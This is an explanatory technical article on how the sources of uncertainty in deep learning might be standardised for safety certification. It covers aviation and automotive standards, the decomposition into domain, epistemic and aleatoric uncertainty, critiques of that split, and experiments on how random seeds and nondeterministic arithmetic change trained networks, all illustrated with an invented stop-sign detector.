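# Standardising the sources of uncertainty in deep learning for safety certification

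## What does certification ask of a deep learning system?

In deep learning, engineers write a general program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and an automatic procedure sets those values from examples. The resulting program, a neural network, can find pedestrians in camera images or runways in the view from a cockpit. A company that wants to put one into a car or an aircraft has to show that the product is safe enough, and certification is the formal way of doing so. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as written confirmation from a third party that a product, service or process meets stated requirements.

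Deep learning complicates certification because chance affects how engineers build a network as well as how it runs. A source of uncertainty is a point in building or running a system where chance or missing knowledge can change its output. Certification has long-established methods for some of these sources, mostly those in hardware, but offers much less for the others.

### Who grants a certificate, and for what

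In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe certify aircraft, engines and propellers. They do not certify software as a separate product, as NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, notes in its comparison of six standards, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*. They approve software only as part of a particular aircraft or piece of equipment, so a neural network is never certified on its own, and a maker who moves it to another aircraft has to seek approval again.

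In the United States, by contrast, the law requires car manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Each standard comes with a test that both the manufacturer and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can run. No third party is involved, so this hardly counts as certification by the definition above. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, is voluntary. A developer who follows it collects the documents from every stage of the work into a "safety case", which independent reviewers examine. NHTSA has doubts about this review because reviewers who are truly independent of a design may not know it well enough to spot its flaws.

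### How severity sets the level of rigour

The more harm a failure could do, the more the developer has to show. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on demonstrating that an airliner's systems comply with the safety rules, classifies failures by effect and gives a permitted frequency for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
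|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion per flight hour, is an average. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Regulators derived the limit from a target of one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions capable of causing such an accident, and divided the target equally among them. The FAA accepts a calculated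 value within a factor of three of the limit. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

Such calculations do not catch design mistakes. Engineers used to find those by exhaustive testing, which is impossible for a system with too many internal states. For these systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a failure determines how rigorous these activities must be. The aviation software guideline DO-178C translates severity into a software level, and ISO 26262 uses an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) illustrates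 the difference between levels. At ASIL A, ISO 26262 highly recommends measuring how many of the program's statements the tests have executed. At ASIL D, it highly recommends a far more laborious criterion, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

As an invented example, with invented figures, suppose a camera network recognises stop signs so that the car can brake if the driver does not. ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from the severity of the possible accident, the driver's exposure to the situation, and its controllability, which is the chance that people can still avoid the harm. Running a stop sign can kill, and drivers meet stop signs on most trips. For the same network at the same junction, the result is ASIL D if the analyst judges that drivers would rarely react in time, but ASIL B if the analyst judges that nearly every driver would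 brake anyway.

NHTSA found the same weakness in a worked example of adaptive cruise control on a curved exit ramp. A rear-end collision in the highest severity class was rated below ASIL A because exposure and controllability scored low. The agency suggests using severity alone, as DO-178C does for software, where nobody has valid statistics for exposure and controllability. This seems safer for a new kind of product such as a stop-sign network, though some in the industry object to the cost.

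### Random faults get a rate, systematic failures get a process

Safety standards divide failures into two classes and demand different evidence for each. A random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, occurs at an unpredictable time, and engineers describe it by a rate. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in design or development and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. According to an ISO definition quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, its probability is 1 once those conditions are met.

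Hardware failure rates are measured in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates* (2024), a Texas Instruments white paper, lists the ISO 26262 limits as 10 FIT at ASIL D and 100 FIT at ASIL B and C. The 2018 edition of the standard expresses the quantity as an average probability of failure per hour over the product's operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). The ASIL D limit is ten times the aviation figure, but the two are not directly comparable. The aviation figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, which usually requires several things to go wrong together, while the car figure counts only random hardware faults.

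The sum of hardware failure rates excludes systematic failures. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that a rate makes little sense for these failures because engineers estimate rates by running a system for a long time and counting its failures, whereas a software failure is reproducible once it has occurred, so there is no excuse for leaving it in. Standards therefore prescribe a development process instead of requiring a failure rate. DO-178C rejects software reliability models outright.

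The border between the classes is partly a convention. Rajaram includes bit flips from radiation in the random failure rate but excludes errors from electromagnetic interference or crosstalk, because good design practice can manage interference. Both look equally accidental to the driver, but the class depends on whether engineers have a remedy at design time. This criterion is hard to apply to a neural network.

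### Why a network's errors fit neither class

Suppose the stop-sign network misses a sign half hidden by a branch. Given the same image and the same arithmetic, it will miss the sign again, so the failure is by definition systematic. The developers can't fix it in the usual way, because no line of code is faulty. They can add pictures of half-hidden signs and train again, but this changes weights throughout the network and may make it miss other signs that it used to recognise. Code coverage also helps little, because a typical network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test image can exercise nearly all of the code.

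Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that such errors are, in effect, also random. Shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image may change the output, and nobody can predict which shifts will. They see hardware failures the same way. When a chip works in one situation and fails in a seemingly identical one, the two situations were not identical down to the atoms, and engineers call the failure random because they cannot know the difference.

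This is a convincing account of what engineers know, but it doesn't justify treating network errors like chip faults. Radiation can corrupt the memory in one car without affecting the next, whereas every car with the same network will miss the same half-hidden sign, and running a second copy of the network on a second chip won't prevent that. A network's error rate also depends on the roads, so a rate measured in one city may be wrong in another.

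In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch add a separate category. They point out that a malfunction is a deviation from a specified function, and that nobody can write a complete specification for interpreting an open road. They call the resulting threat a performance limitation and attribute it to lack of knowledge. This fits the stop-sign case better than either of the older labels. It also matches a gap in ISO 26262, whose hardware part excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems.

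An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose 100,000 cars each run for 500 hours a year, or 50 million hours in total. Hardware that fails at exactly the maximum rate ASIL D allows would produce an average of half a dangerous failure a year across the fleet. If each car meets two stop signs an hour and the network overlooks one sign in 10,000, the fleet overlooks 10,000 signs a year. Drivers will catch most of them. The hardware failure rate includes none of these misses, and even a perfectly documented development process could not be used to tell whether the true number was 1,000 or 100,000.

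### Where chance enters, from road images to a running network

Regulators have accepted that they must examine how developers build the network. EASA (2026) states that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and its 2024 concept paper lists "particular sources of uncertainties" among the challenges for its guidance. EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, issued in November 2025, are still a proposal. EASA and the avionics company Daedalean had earlier adapted the classical V-shaped development cycle into a W-shaped one. The new cycle adds steps to manage the data and the learning process and to verify them, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*.

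**Collecting and labelling data.** The stop-sign team uses camera cars to collect 200,000 images. Which signs appear in them depends on the routes, the season and the weather; a dry winter means few signs under snow. People then label the signs by hand. Two labellers may disagree about a sign that is mostly hidden behind a lorry, so what the network learns from that image depends on who labelled it. The team also splits the images at random into training and test sets.

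Training starts from random weights, shows the network the images in random order and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. A random number generator supplies the starting weights and the image order, and the number that starts it, the seed, fixes the whole sequence it produces. Training on the same data with the same recipe but another seed produces a different network, perhaps better with faded signs and worse at dusk. Such differences are called training variation. Reusing the seed repeats the random choices, but the result may still differ slightly if the computers add up their numbers in another order. A report by EASA and Daedalean, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), contrasts training with compiling a program, because everything in the training process, including the specialised hardware, influences the output.

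At some point the team stops training and freezes the network's weights. This frozen network is the item put forward for certification. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, defines a similar term, "baseline", as an approved version that serves as the basis for later changes. All the cars get the same weights, so the randomness of training doesn't make them differ from one another. But if the team trained twenty networks and kept the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, and it will probably fall on new signs. Retraining the network next year would bring in the randomness of training again.

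The car's processor is much smaller than the machines used for training, so engineers convert the network to run on it by rounding the weights to coarser numbers, and a compiler rearranges the calculations. Even when both steps work correctly, they shift the outputs slightly, which is called arithmetic variation. This matters near a threshold, because if the car reacts only to scores above 0.5, it will no longer react to a sign whose score falls from 0.501 to 0.499 in the conversion. Engineers often use a sample of images to decide how to round, and the choice of sample adds more randomness. Strictly speaking, test results from before the conversion apply to a different item.

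Running the system introduces random hardware faults and the risk that an answer comes too late to be useful. Most of the uncertainty usually comes from outside the car, such as dirt on the lens, low sun, or a sign design from another country. A developer limits this by stating an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is approved to work. Of the uncertainty that remains, the part that more data would reduce is called epistemic, and the rest is called aleatoric.

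EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will monitor a deployed system for degraded performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour. This is difficult for the stop-sign network because cars can send back images in which it reported a sign, but a missed sign triggers no report. The team therefore gets the least data about the errors it most needs to find. What it learns from monitoring may lead it to retrain the network with new data and a new random seed.

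### Four meanings of "standardising"

Standardising a source of uncertainty can mean agreeing on terms, a measurement, a control or an acceptance limit. In practice, people can easily agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

ISO 26262 devotes its whole first volume to defining terms, because test results depend on those definitions. Suppose two laboratories correctly test the same stop-sign network but define a miss differently. One counts every video frame in which the network fails to report a visible sign, and publishes a miss rate of 2%. The other counts only signs that the network never reports before the car reaches the line, and publishes a rate of 0.01%.

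An agreed measurement defines both a term and the procedure for measuring it. In aviation, DO-160, which the FAA recognises, sets test conditions and procedures for environmental stresses such as vibration and temperature. Chip failure rates have no single agreed procedure. Rajaram describes two widely accepted handbooks for estimating them, one of which leaves out solder joints and so gives more optimistic results. Suppliers' figures are comparable only if all suppliers make the same assumptions or at least state them. A measurement of training variation would likewise need to specify how many seeds to use, which test images to use and which measure of spread to report.

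A control is something the developer must do or build, however large or small the problem is measured to be. Examples include coding rules and memory that corrects flipped bits. For the stop-sign network, a control might require the team to record every seed and store the frozen weights securely. Controls can work without any measurement, and software certification has relied on them for decades. However, the level of safety may vary with how each developer applies them, as NHTSA observes of standards that prescribe only a process.

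An acceptance limit is a number that separates pass from fail, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or 10 FIT. It is the most attractive of the four to a regulator but the least useful on its own. Under a limit of no more than one missed sign in 10,000, the stop-sign network would pass in one of the two laboratories above and fail in the other.

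## How can the kinds of uncertainty be defined?

Uncertainty is epistemic if engineers can reduce it and aleatoric if they cannot, but it is not always clear which applies. Suppose a lorry hides most of a road sign from the camera a car uses to detect stop signs. Training on more pictures of lorries will not reveal what is behind this one, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. But if the car also has a map that marks stop signs, most of that uncertainty disappears, which means it was reducible.

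Even a coin toss, the textbook case of pure chance, has this problem, because anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" therefore have a clear meaning only within a chosen model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary between them as a decision about "where to stop refining". The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen asked in the title of a 2009 paper whether the distinction matters. In their view, as summarised in *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), practitioners use the two words to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce. This works well inside one team but is awkward for certification, because a manufacturer could label a weakness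 "irreducible" by deciding not to fix it.

### One formula with three terms

In *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) tried to end the confusion over terminology by giving each kind of uncertainty a mathematical expression. They wrote with safety certification in mind.

Call the training images X and their labels Y, and call a new image x* and its correct label y*. The quantity of interest is the probability of the new image and its label together, given the training data. By the chain rule, the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

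p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) · p(y* | x*, X, Y)

The first factor leaves out Y, on the assumption that old labels carry no extra information about which images will turn up. The second factor needs a model to predict the label, and the data never single out one model. So the formula averages the predictions of all models M in some family, and weights each model by its plausibility:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(M | x*, X, Y) · p(y* | x*, X, Y, M) dM

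Putting the second line into the first gives the full proposal:

p(x*, y* | X, Y) = p(x* | X) · ∫ p(M | x*, X, Y) · p(y* | x*, X, Y, M) dM

Brando and colleagues call the first factor, p(x* | X), domain uncertainty. It depends on how usual the new image is among the training images, not on the label or the network. Epistemic uncertainty corresponds to the weighting p(M | x*, X, Y) and the integral over it, and appears as disagreement between plausible models. The last factor, p(y* | x*, X, Y, M), is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of possible answers that remains once the image and the model are fixed, as with the sign behind the lorry.

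The remedy depends on which kind of uncertainty dominates. In the table below, the middle column follows the paper, and the right-hand column applies it to the stop-sign network.

| Dominant uncertainty | Likely cause | What the stop-sign team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Warn the driver, and collect images of the new conditions |
| Epistemic | The family of models is too narrow or biased | Try other network designs |
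| Aleatoric | The inputs leave out something relevant | Add a map or another sensor |

A toy example in the paper, with one input and one output, shows that one kind of uncertainty can be high while another is low. Data points are scarce in one part of the input range, so domain uncertainty is high, yet several networks give nearly the same answer because the data on either side make the curve obvious. In another part, the answers scatter widely, but the networks still agree on the median. Brando and colleagues warn that networks won't necessarily disagree more where inputs are rarer. This is the best safety argument for a separate domain term, since a car's networks may not disagree in fog even if fog was rare in their training data.

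### The stop sign in fog

Suppose the input is described only as "fog", which has a probability of 0.02 in the training data. The team has two networks it considers equally plausible. For a sign in fog, one gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the joint probability of fog and "stop" is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014.

These are probabilities, and a developer who wants to know how much uncertainty is of each kind needs a further measure. The usual one is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty choice between two answers. For a probability p, it is

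H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The averaged prediction has an entropy of H(0.7) = 0.88 bits, which is the total uncertainty. The individual networks have entropies of H(0.9) = 0.47 and H(0.5) = 1.00 bits, which average 0.73 bits. This is the aleatoric part, because it would remain on average even if the team learned which network was right. The other 0.15 bits come from the disagreement between the networks and count as epistemic.

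The epistemic share depends on which measure of uncertainty is split. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy split as the most widely used, but prefers to split the variance. For the sign in fog, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.17 is aleatoric and 0.04 epistemic. This makes the epistemic share 19%, compared with 17% under the entropy split. The difference is small here, but a limit on the epistemic share would need to specify the formula.

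### What the joint value hides

Brando and colleagues recommend the joint value as a single integrated measure, for example to decide when a human should step in. On its own it is a poor guide, because very different situations can have the same joint value. If ordinary daylight has a probability of 0.7, and both networks give "stop" a probability of 0.02 because the road clearly has no signs, the joint value for "stop" is again 0.014, as it was in fog. But in fog the car is in rare conditions and probably facing a stop sign, while in daylight the conditions are ordinary and there is almost certainly no sign.

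Adding the joint values for every answer recovers the domain term. In fog, "stop" has 0.014 and "no stop" has 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, which add up to 0.02, the probability of fog. The disagreement between the networks can't be recovered, because the integral has averaged it away. Two networks that both give 0.7 have zero epistemic uncertainty, yet they produce the same joint values as the pair that gives 0.9 and 0.5.

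This objection also applies to the follow-up. The 2023 paper announced an extended version with implementation details, and its nearest successor is by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*. Only Brando worked on both. The successor keeps the three kinds and argues that only the joint distribution represents them coherently. It is right that a prediction of the label alone leaves out whether the input was valid. All three kinds affect the joint distribution, but an assessor who wants to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty needs the individual models' predictions as well.

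The joint value also depends on the units of the input when that input is continuous. Treating the weather as a list of categories avoids this problem, but a camera image is closer to a point in a continuous space, where p(x* | X) becomes a density, or probability per unit of input. If the only input were visibility, a density of 0.002 per metre would be the same as 2 per kilometre, and the joint value for a prediction of 0.7 would be either 0.0014 or 1.4. The effect is enormous with images, because engineers routinely rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, which multiplies the density by 255 once for every pixel value in the image. A pass mark for the joint value would be meaningless without a fixed input format. Comparing two images in the same format is safer, because a simple rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor, but switching to a logarithmic brightness scale could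 reverse their order.

The formula omits noise in the inputs on the assumption that it is negligible. For a camera, this is acceptable as long as the noise is the same in training and in use, because the networks then learn from noisy images and the noise only makes some of their answers less certain. If a sensor grows noisier with age, that condition no longer holds, and the change would appear, if at all, as domain uncertainty.

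A bigger gap is that the formula has no term for variation between training runs. The paper identifies each model M by its hyperparameters, the choices engineers make before training, such as the number of layers, so two networks of the same design that started from different seeds share one M. The paper lists "procedural" among the synonyms for epistemic uncertainty, so the definition may have been meant to include this variation. Letting M stand for a particular set of trained weights would repair the formula. Even then, the averaged prediction of 0.7 comes from two networks, whereas the car carries one frozen network. If that network gives 0.9, the car acts on 0.9, and its output doesn't show that the other network would have given 0.5.

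The formula leaves out hardware faults because it assumes that the computer evaluates each model correctly. One could add a variable for the state of the hardware and average over that too. But engineers state hardware faults as a rate per hour, while every term in the formula applies to a single image, so one would first have to convert the hourly rate into a rate per image. The proposal is also a position paper, with one toy dataset and no test on a safety system. In the terms of the previous section, it offers definitions but no measurements, controls or limits.

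### Chance in training, missing data and shared bias

Other researchers do treat training variation, which comes from chance in training, as a separate kind of uncertainty. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, call it "procedural variability" and distinguish it from "data variability", which depends on how well the training set represents the world. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had already made the same distinction, and also included a term for the error of the best network that the chosen design allows.

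An example with invented numbers shows how to separate the variance due to chance in training from the variance due to the data. The stop-sign team collects two training sets in different months and trains two networks on each. For the same sign, the networks from the first set give 0.9 and 0.7, and those from the second give 0.7 and 0.5. The variance of all four answers is 0.02. Within each training set, the answers lie 0.1 on either side of their average, so chance in training contributes 0.01. The averages for the two sets, 0.8 and 0.6, lie 0.1 on either side of the overall average, so the data contribute the other 0.01. A team with only the first training set could not detect the variance due to the data.

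A deep ensemble, the most common tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty, is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that disagreement among these networks reflects only chance in training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend the method. They simulated new training sets by randomly reweighting the existing examples, retrained from several seeds each time, and found that the seeds contributed more to the uncertainty than the data did in all four tasks they tried. They conclude that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. This seems risky for a safety case, because if the training set has no picture of a stop sign under snow, reweighting will not create one. Jiménez and colleagues also tested ensembles trained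 on resampled data and found that they still underestimated total epistemic uncertainty.

Their more serious finding is that errors shared by all the networks can be counted as aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic. They built an artificial problem in which the correct curve swings rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all the networks in a deep ensemble missed the curve in much the same way, because training methods that discourage complicated solutions had smoothed out their predictions. The epistemic estimate was low because the predictions were similar. Each network's noise estimate included its own errors, so the aleatoric estimate was high where there was hardly any noise.

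This can lead a team to choose the wrong remedy from the table above. Suppose every stop-sign network gives 0.5 for a snow-covered sign because none has learned from such signs. The entropy split gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The team would conclude that the camera doesn't capture enough information and buy another sensor, when training on a few thousand winter pictures might have solved the problem. Brando and colleagues associate a biased family of models with high epistemic uncertainty, but if every model in the family has the same bias, there is no disagreement to measure. For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to check for bias separately on held-out data or with expert knowledge, to combine several methods, and to treat any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

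They list five sources of uncertainty: the limits of the network design, bias from training, the choice of data, randomness in training, and a shift between training and use. The last is broader than Brando's domain term because it also includes changes in the right answer for a familiar image. For example, if a country changed its traffic rules so that drivers had to stop at an existing sign, the images would look the same and p(x* | X) would not change.

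The same term can also have different meanings. Brando and colleagues list "data uncertainty" as a possible synonym for domain uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues use it for the effect of having drawn one training set rather than another, and Kirchhof and colleagues use it for noise in the right answer. Brando and colleagues also list "systematic" as a synonym for "epistemic", but safety engineers already use "systematic" for failures caused by design flaws.

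### Whether the split is coherent

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about more than names. In their example, a learner has narrowed the plausible models down to two. Applied to the stop sign, one model would assign a probability of one to the object being a stop sign, and the other a probability of zero. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of plausible models remaining, because only two are left. A third school defines it by distance from the training data, and would need to know how many similar images the learner was trained on.

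Under the entropy formula, these two opposite beliefs give the full 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. A learner that finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which many people would call complete ignorance, gets only 0.28 bits. *An Isotropic Approach* lists this among the faults of the entropy measure and says the variance split avoids them. But variance ranks this example the same way, giving 0.25 to the two opposite beliefs and 0.08 to ignorance. The right ranking depends on how the number will be used. An engineer choosing which image to label next may want to find disagreement, whereas an assessor may care more about ignorance.

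The definition of aleatoric uncertainty is also disputed. Fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve leaves some error, however much data is added. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curve would. Brando and colleagues take the second view, attributing epistemic uncertainty to a narrow family of models. A standard would also have to choose, or two developers could report the same defect as different kinds of uncertainty.

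Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call the existing discussion incoherent. They argue that people use two words for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the average entropy of the individual models, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinitely more data. The 0.73 bits in the fog example is an average entropy, which is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after infinitely more data. They checked such estimates on simple models for which they could calculate the exact answer. The estimates were far off with few observations and improved with more data.

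They propose to start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and the reducible part is the amount by which more data would be expected to lower it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that braking for a sign that isn't there has a loss of 1 and running a real stop sign has a loss of 20. If the probability of a stop sign is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for braking and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for driving on, so the car should brake and the uncertainty is 0.3. The expected loss of braking would be 0.1 if the team learned that the first network was right and 0.5 if it learned that the second was, which still averages 0.3. The car would brake in either case, so for this decision learning which network is right would not reduce the uncertainty, although the entropy split gave a reducible part of 0.15 bits. If needless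 braking were so dangerous that the car should brake only above a probability of 0.6, the two networks' probabilities would lead to different actions, and some of the uncertainty would be reducible.

This suits certification better than a general-purpose entropy, because safety standards already grade failures by their consequences. But somebody has to decide how serious each error is, and two manufacturers that decide differently would report different uncertainties for the same network. Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that a model's own uncertainty does not reliably indicate whether to trust it. Whatever definition a standard adopts, the developer still has to test the network against correct answers from an outside source.

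### How well the parts can be estimated

Even an agreed definition is of little use if nobody can measure the uncertainties it defines. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. If the two estimates are so closely correlated, a developer can't use them to choose between a new sensor and a new network.

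In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on data for which they could calculate the correct uncertainties. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers from known kinds of function and known noise. The methods' estimates had correlations with the correct values of 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic. The correct values of the two uncertainties were also correlated with each other, at 0.42 on average when epistemic uncertainty was measured by variance, so some of the overlap between estimates is real. Compared with this true correlation, the methods mix the two up less than earlier work suggested. However, all the tasks involved predicting a number from a table of data, and camera images may well be harder.

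The same team tested whether epistemic estimates can replace a domain check. They trained the methods on the chemistry of white wines and tested how well they detected red ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple measure of distance from the training data scored 0.98. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the distance measure's score dropped to 0.54 and the best of the 17 methods reached 0.67. A classifier trained on both colours still scored 0.95, so the wines could still be told apart. By analogy, the stop-sign network's domain check might catch thick fog but miss a foreign sign that combines familiar colours and shapes in a new way. A requirement to detect unfamiliar inputs should therefore state which kinds the test will use.

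The number of networks also affects the result. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two values. The restriction applies when the aleatoric value is at or below 1/N bits for N networks. The fog example, with two networks and 0.73 bits, is above this limit, but a good network gives confident answers to most images, so its aleatoric value will usually be below it. Suppose two networks give an average prediction of 0.95, with a total entropy of 0.29 bits. The aleatoric part is smallest when one network gives 1.0 and the other 0.9, but even then it is 0.23 bits, about four-fifths of the total. Ten networks with the same average could reduce it to 0.10 bits, if nine gave 1.0 and one gave 0.5. A developer could therefore change the reported split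 just by training more networks.

Larger networks have the opposite effect. When Christensen and colleagues enlarged the networks from 4 million to 41 million weights in their experiments on small images, the epistemic share fell to about 20%. Part of this drop comes from the restriction itself, because larger networks give more confident answers. A low epistemic share is therefore weak evidence that the training data were sufficient.

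*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) argues that developers can build the separation into a network. Its method trains one part of the network to predict the network's own reducible errors and another to learn how ambiguous the labels are. Across five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse, and the aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between human labellers. The separation depends on a record of that ambiguity, which the stop-sign team could create by paying several people to label each half-hidden sign. "Aleatoric" would then mean how far people disagree about the picture, and an assessor could check this by hiring other labellers.

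## How much does chance in training change a network?

Two stop-sign networks that differ only through training variation will usually have almost the same error rate. But they will make some of their mistakes on different signs, and they can differ widely in properties that training did not target, such as how well they withstand small changes to an image.

### Five ways in for chance

The initial weights usually come from a bell curve around zero. They must differ, because identical weights would receive identical adjustments and the units in a layer would all learn the same thing. The order of the training images matters because each batch acts on a network that earlier batches have changed.

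Data augmentation randomly alters each training image, so that a limited dataset provides more varied examples. The stop-sign team might crop or darken its pictures, but it wouldn't mirror them, since real signs don't have reversed lettering. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.

The fifth source is parallel computation. A graphics processor adds up partial results in whatever order they arrive, which changes the rounding. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test. Engineers cannot control this variation with a seed. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

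A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same network twice. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the researchers seeded the main program but did not enforce repeatable arithmetic, and the helper programs that altered the images still drew their own random numbers. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reported that runs of a Go-playing program varied considerably even with a fixed seed. But in *Medical Image Segmentation based on Deep Active Contour and Mean Curvature Loss* (2026), rerunning one of the networks with the original seed reproduced the published scores to four decimal places.

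### How one bit becomes a different network

For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network 100 times, varying that source and holding the others constant. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In the table, disagreement is the share of test images that two of the networks classify differently.

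| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Parallel arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Any one of the sources produces nearly the full effect of all of them combined. The last row shows why. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the altered and original networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After all 500 passes, both networks had an accuracy of about 90%, but networks that initially differ by one bit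 still disagree on about one test image in ten.

This instability occurs only in networks with more than one layer. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a single-layer model, the altered copies stayed close to each other throughout training and ended with identical predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. They found the same pattern in a small language model whose random operations included a form of dropout. Varying those operations, the initial weights or a single bit produced about the same amount of disagreement.

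A standard that controlled four of the five sources would therefore barely reduce training variation, because a small change to a single weight early in training is enough to cause nearly all of it. Requiring developers to record their seeds would help them repeat a training run exactly only if the rule also covered the parallel arithmetic.

The timing of the randomness also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, nudged one copy and then trained both identically, with all other randomness removed. Nudging a single weight early in training reliably sent the two copies to different solutions, but the same nudge later did not. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 passes and let randomness in from then on, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. The two results seem to conflict,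 but Kwok and colleagues applied only one nudge, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks already trained on another task are orders of magnitude more stable than networks starting from random weights.

### Are some seeds better than others?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers would regard a gap between the worst and best seeds of that size as a publishable advance. Training for twice as long with 500 seeds hardly narrowed the spread. Picard also tested three networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, which he expected to be an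 underestimate because every run of a network started from the same pre-trained weights, except in the last layer.

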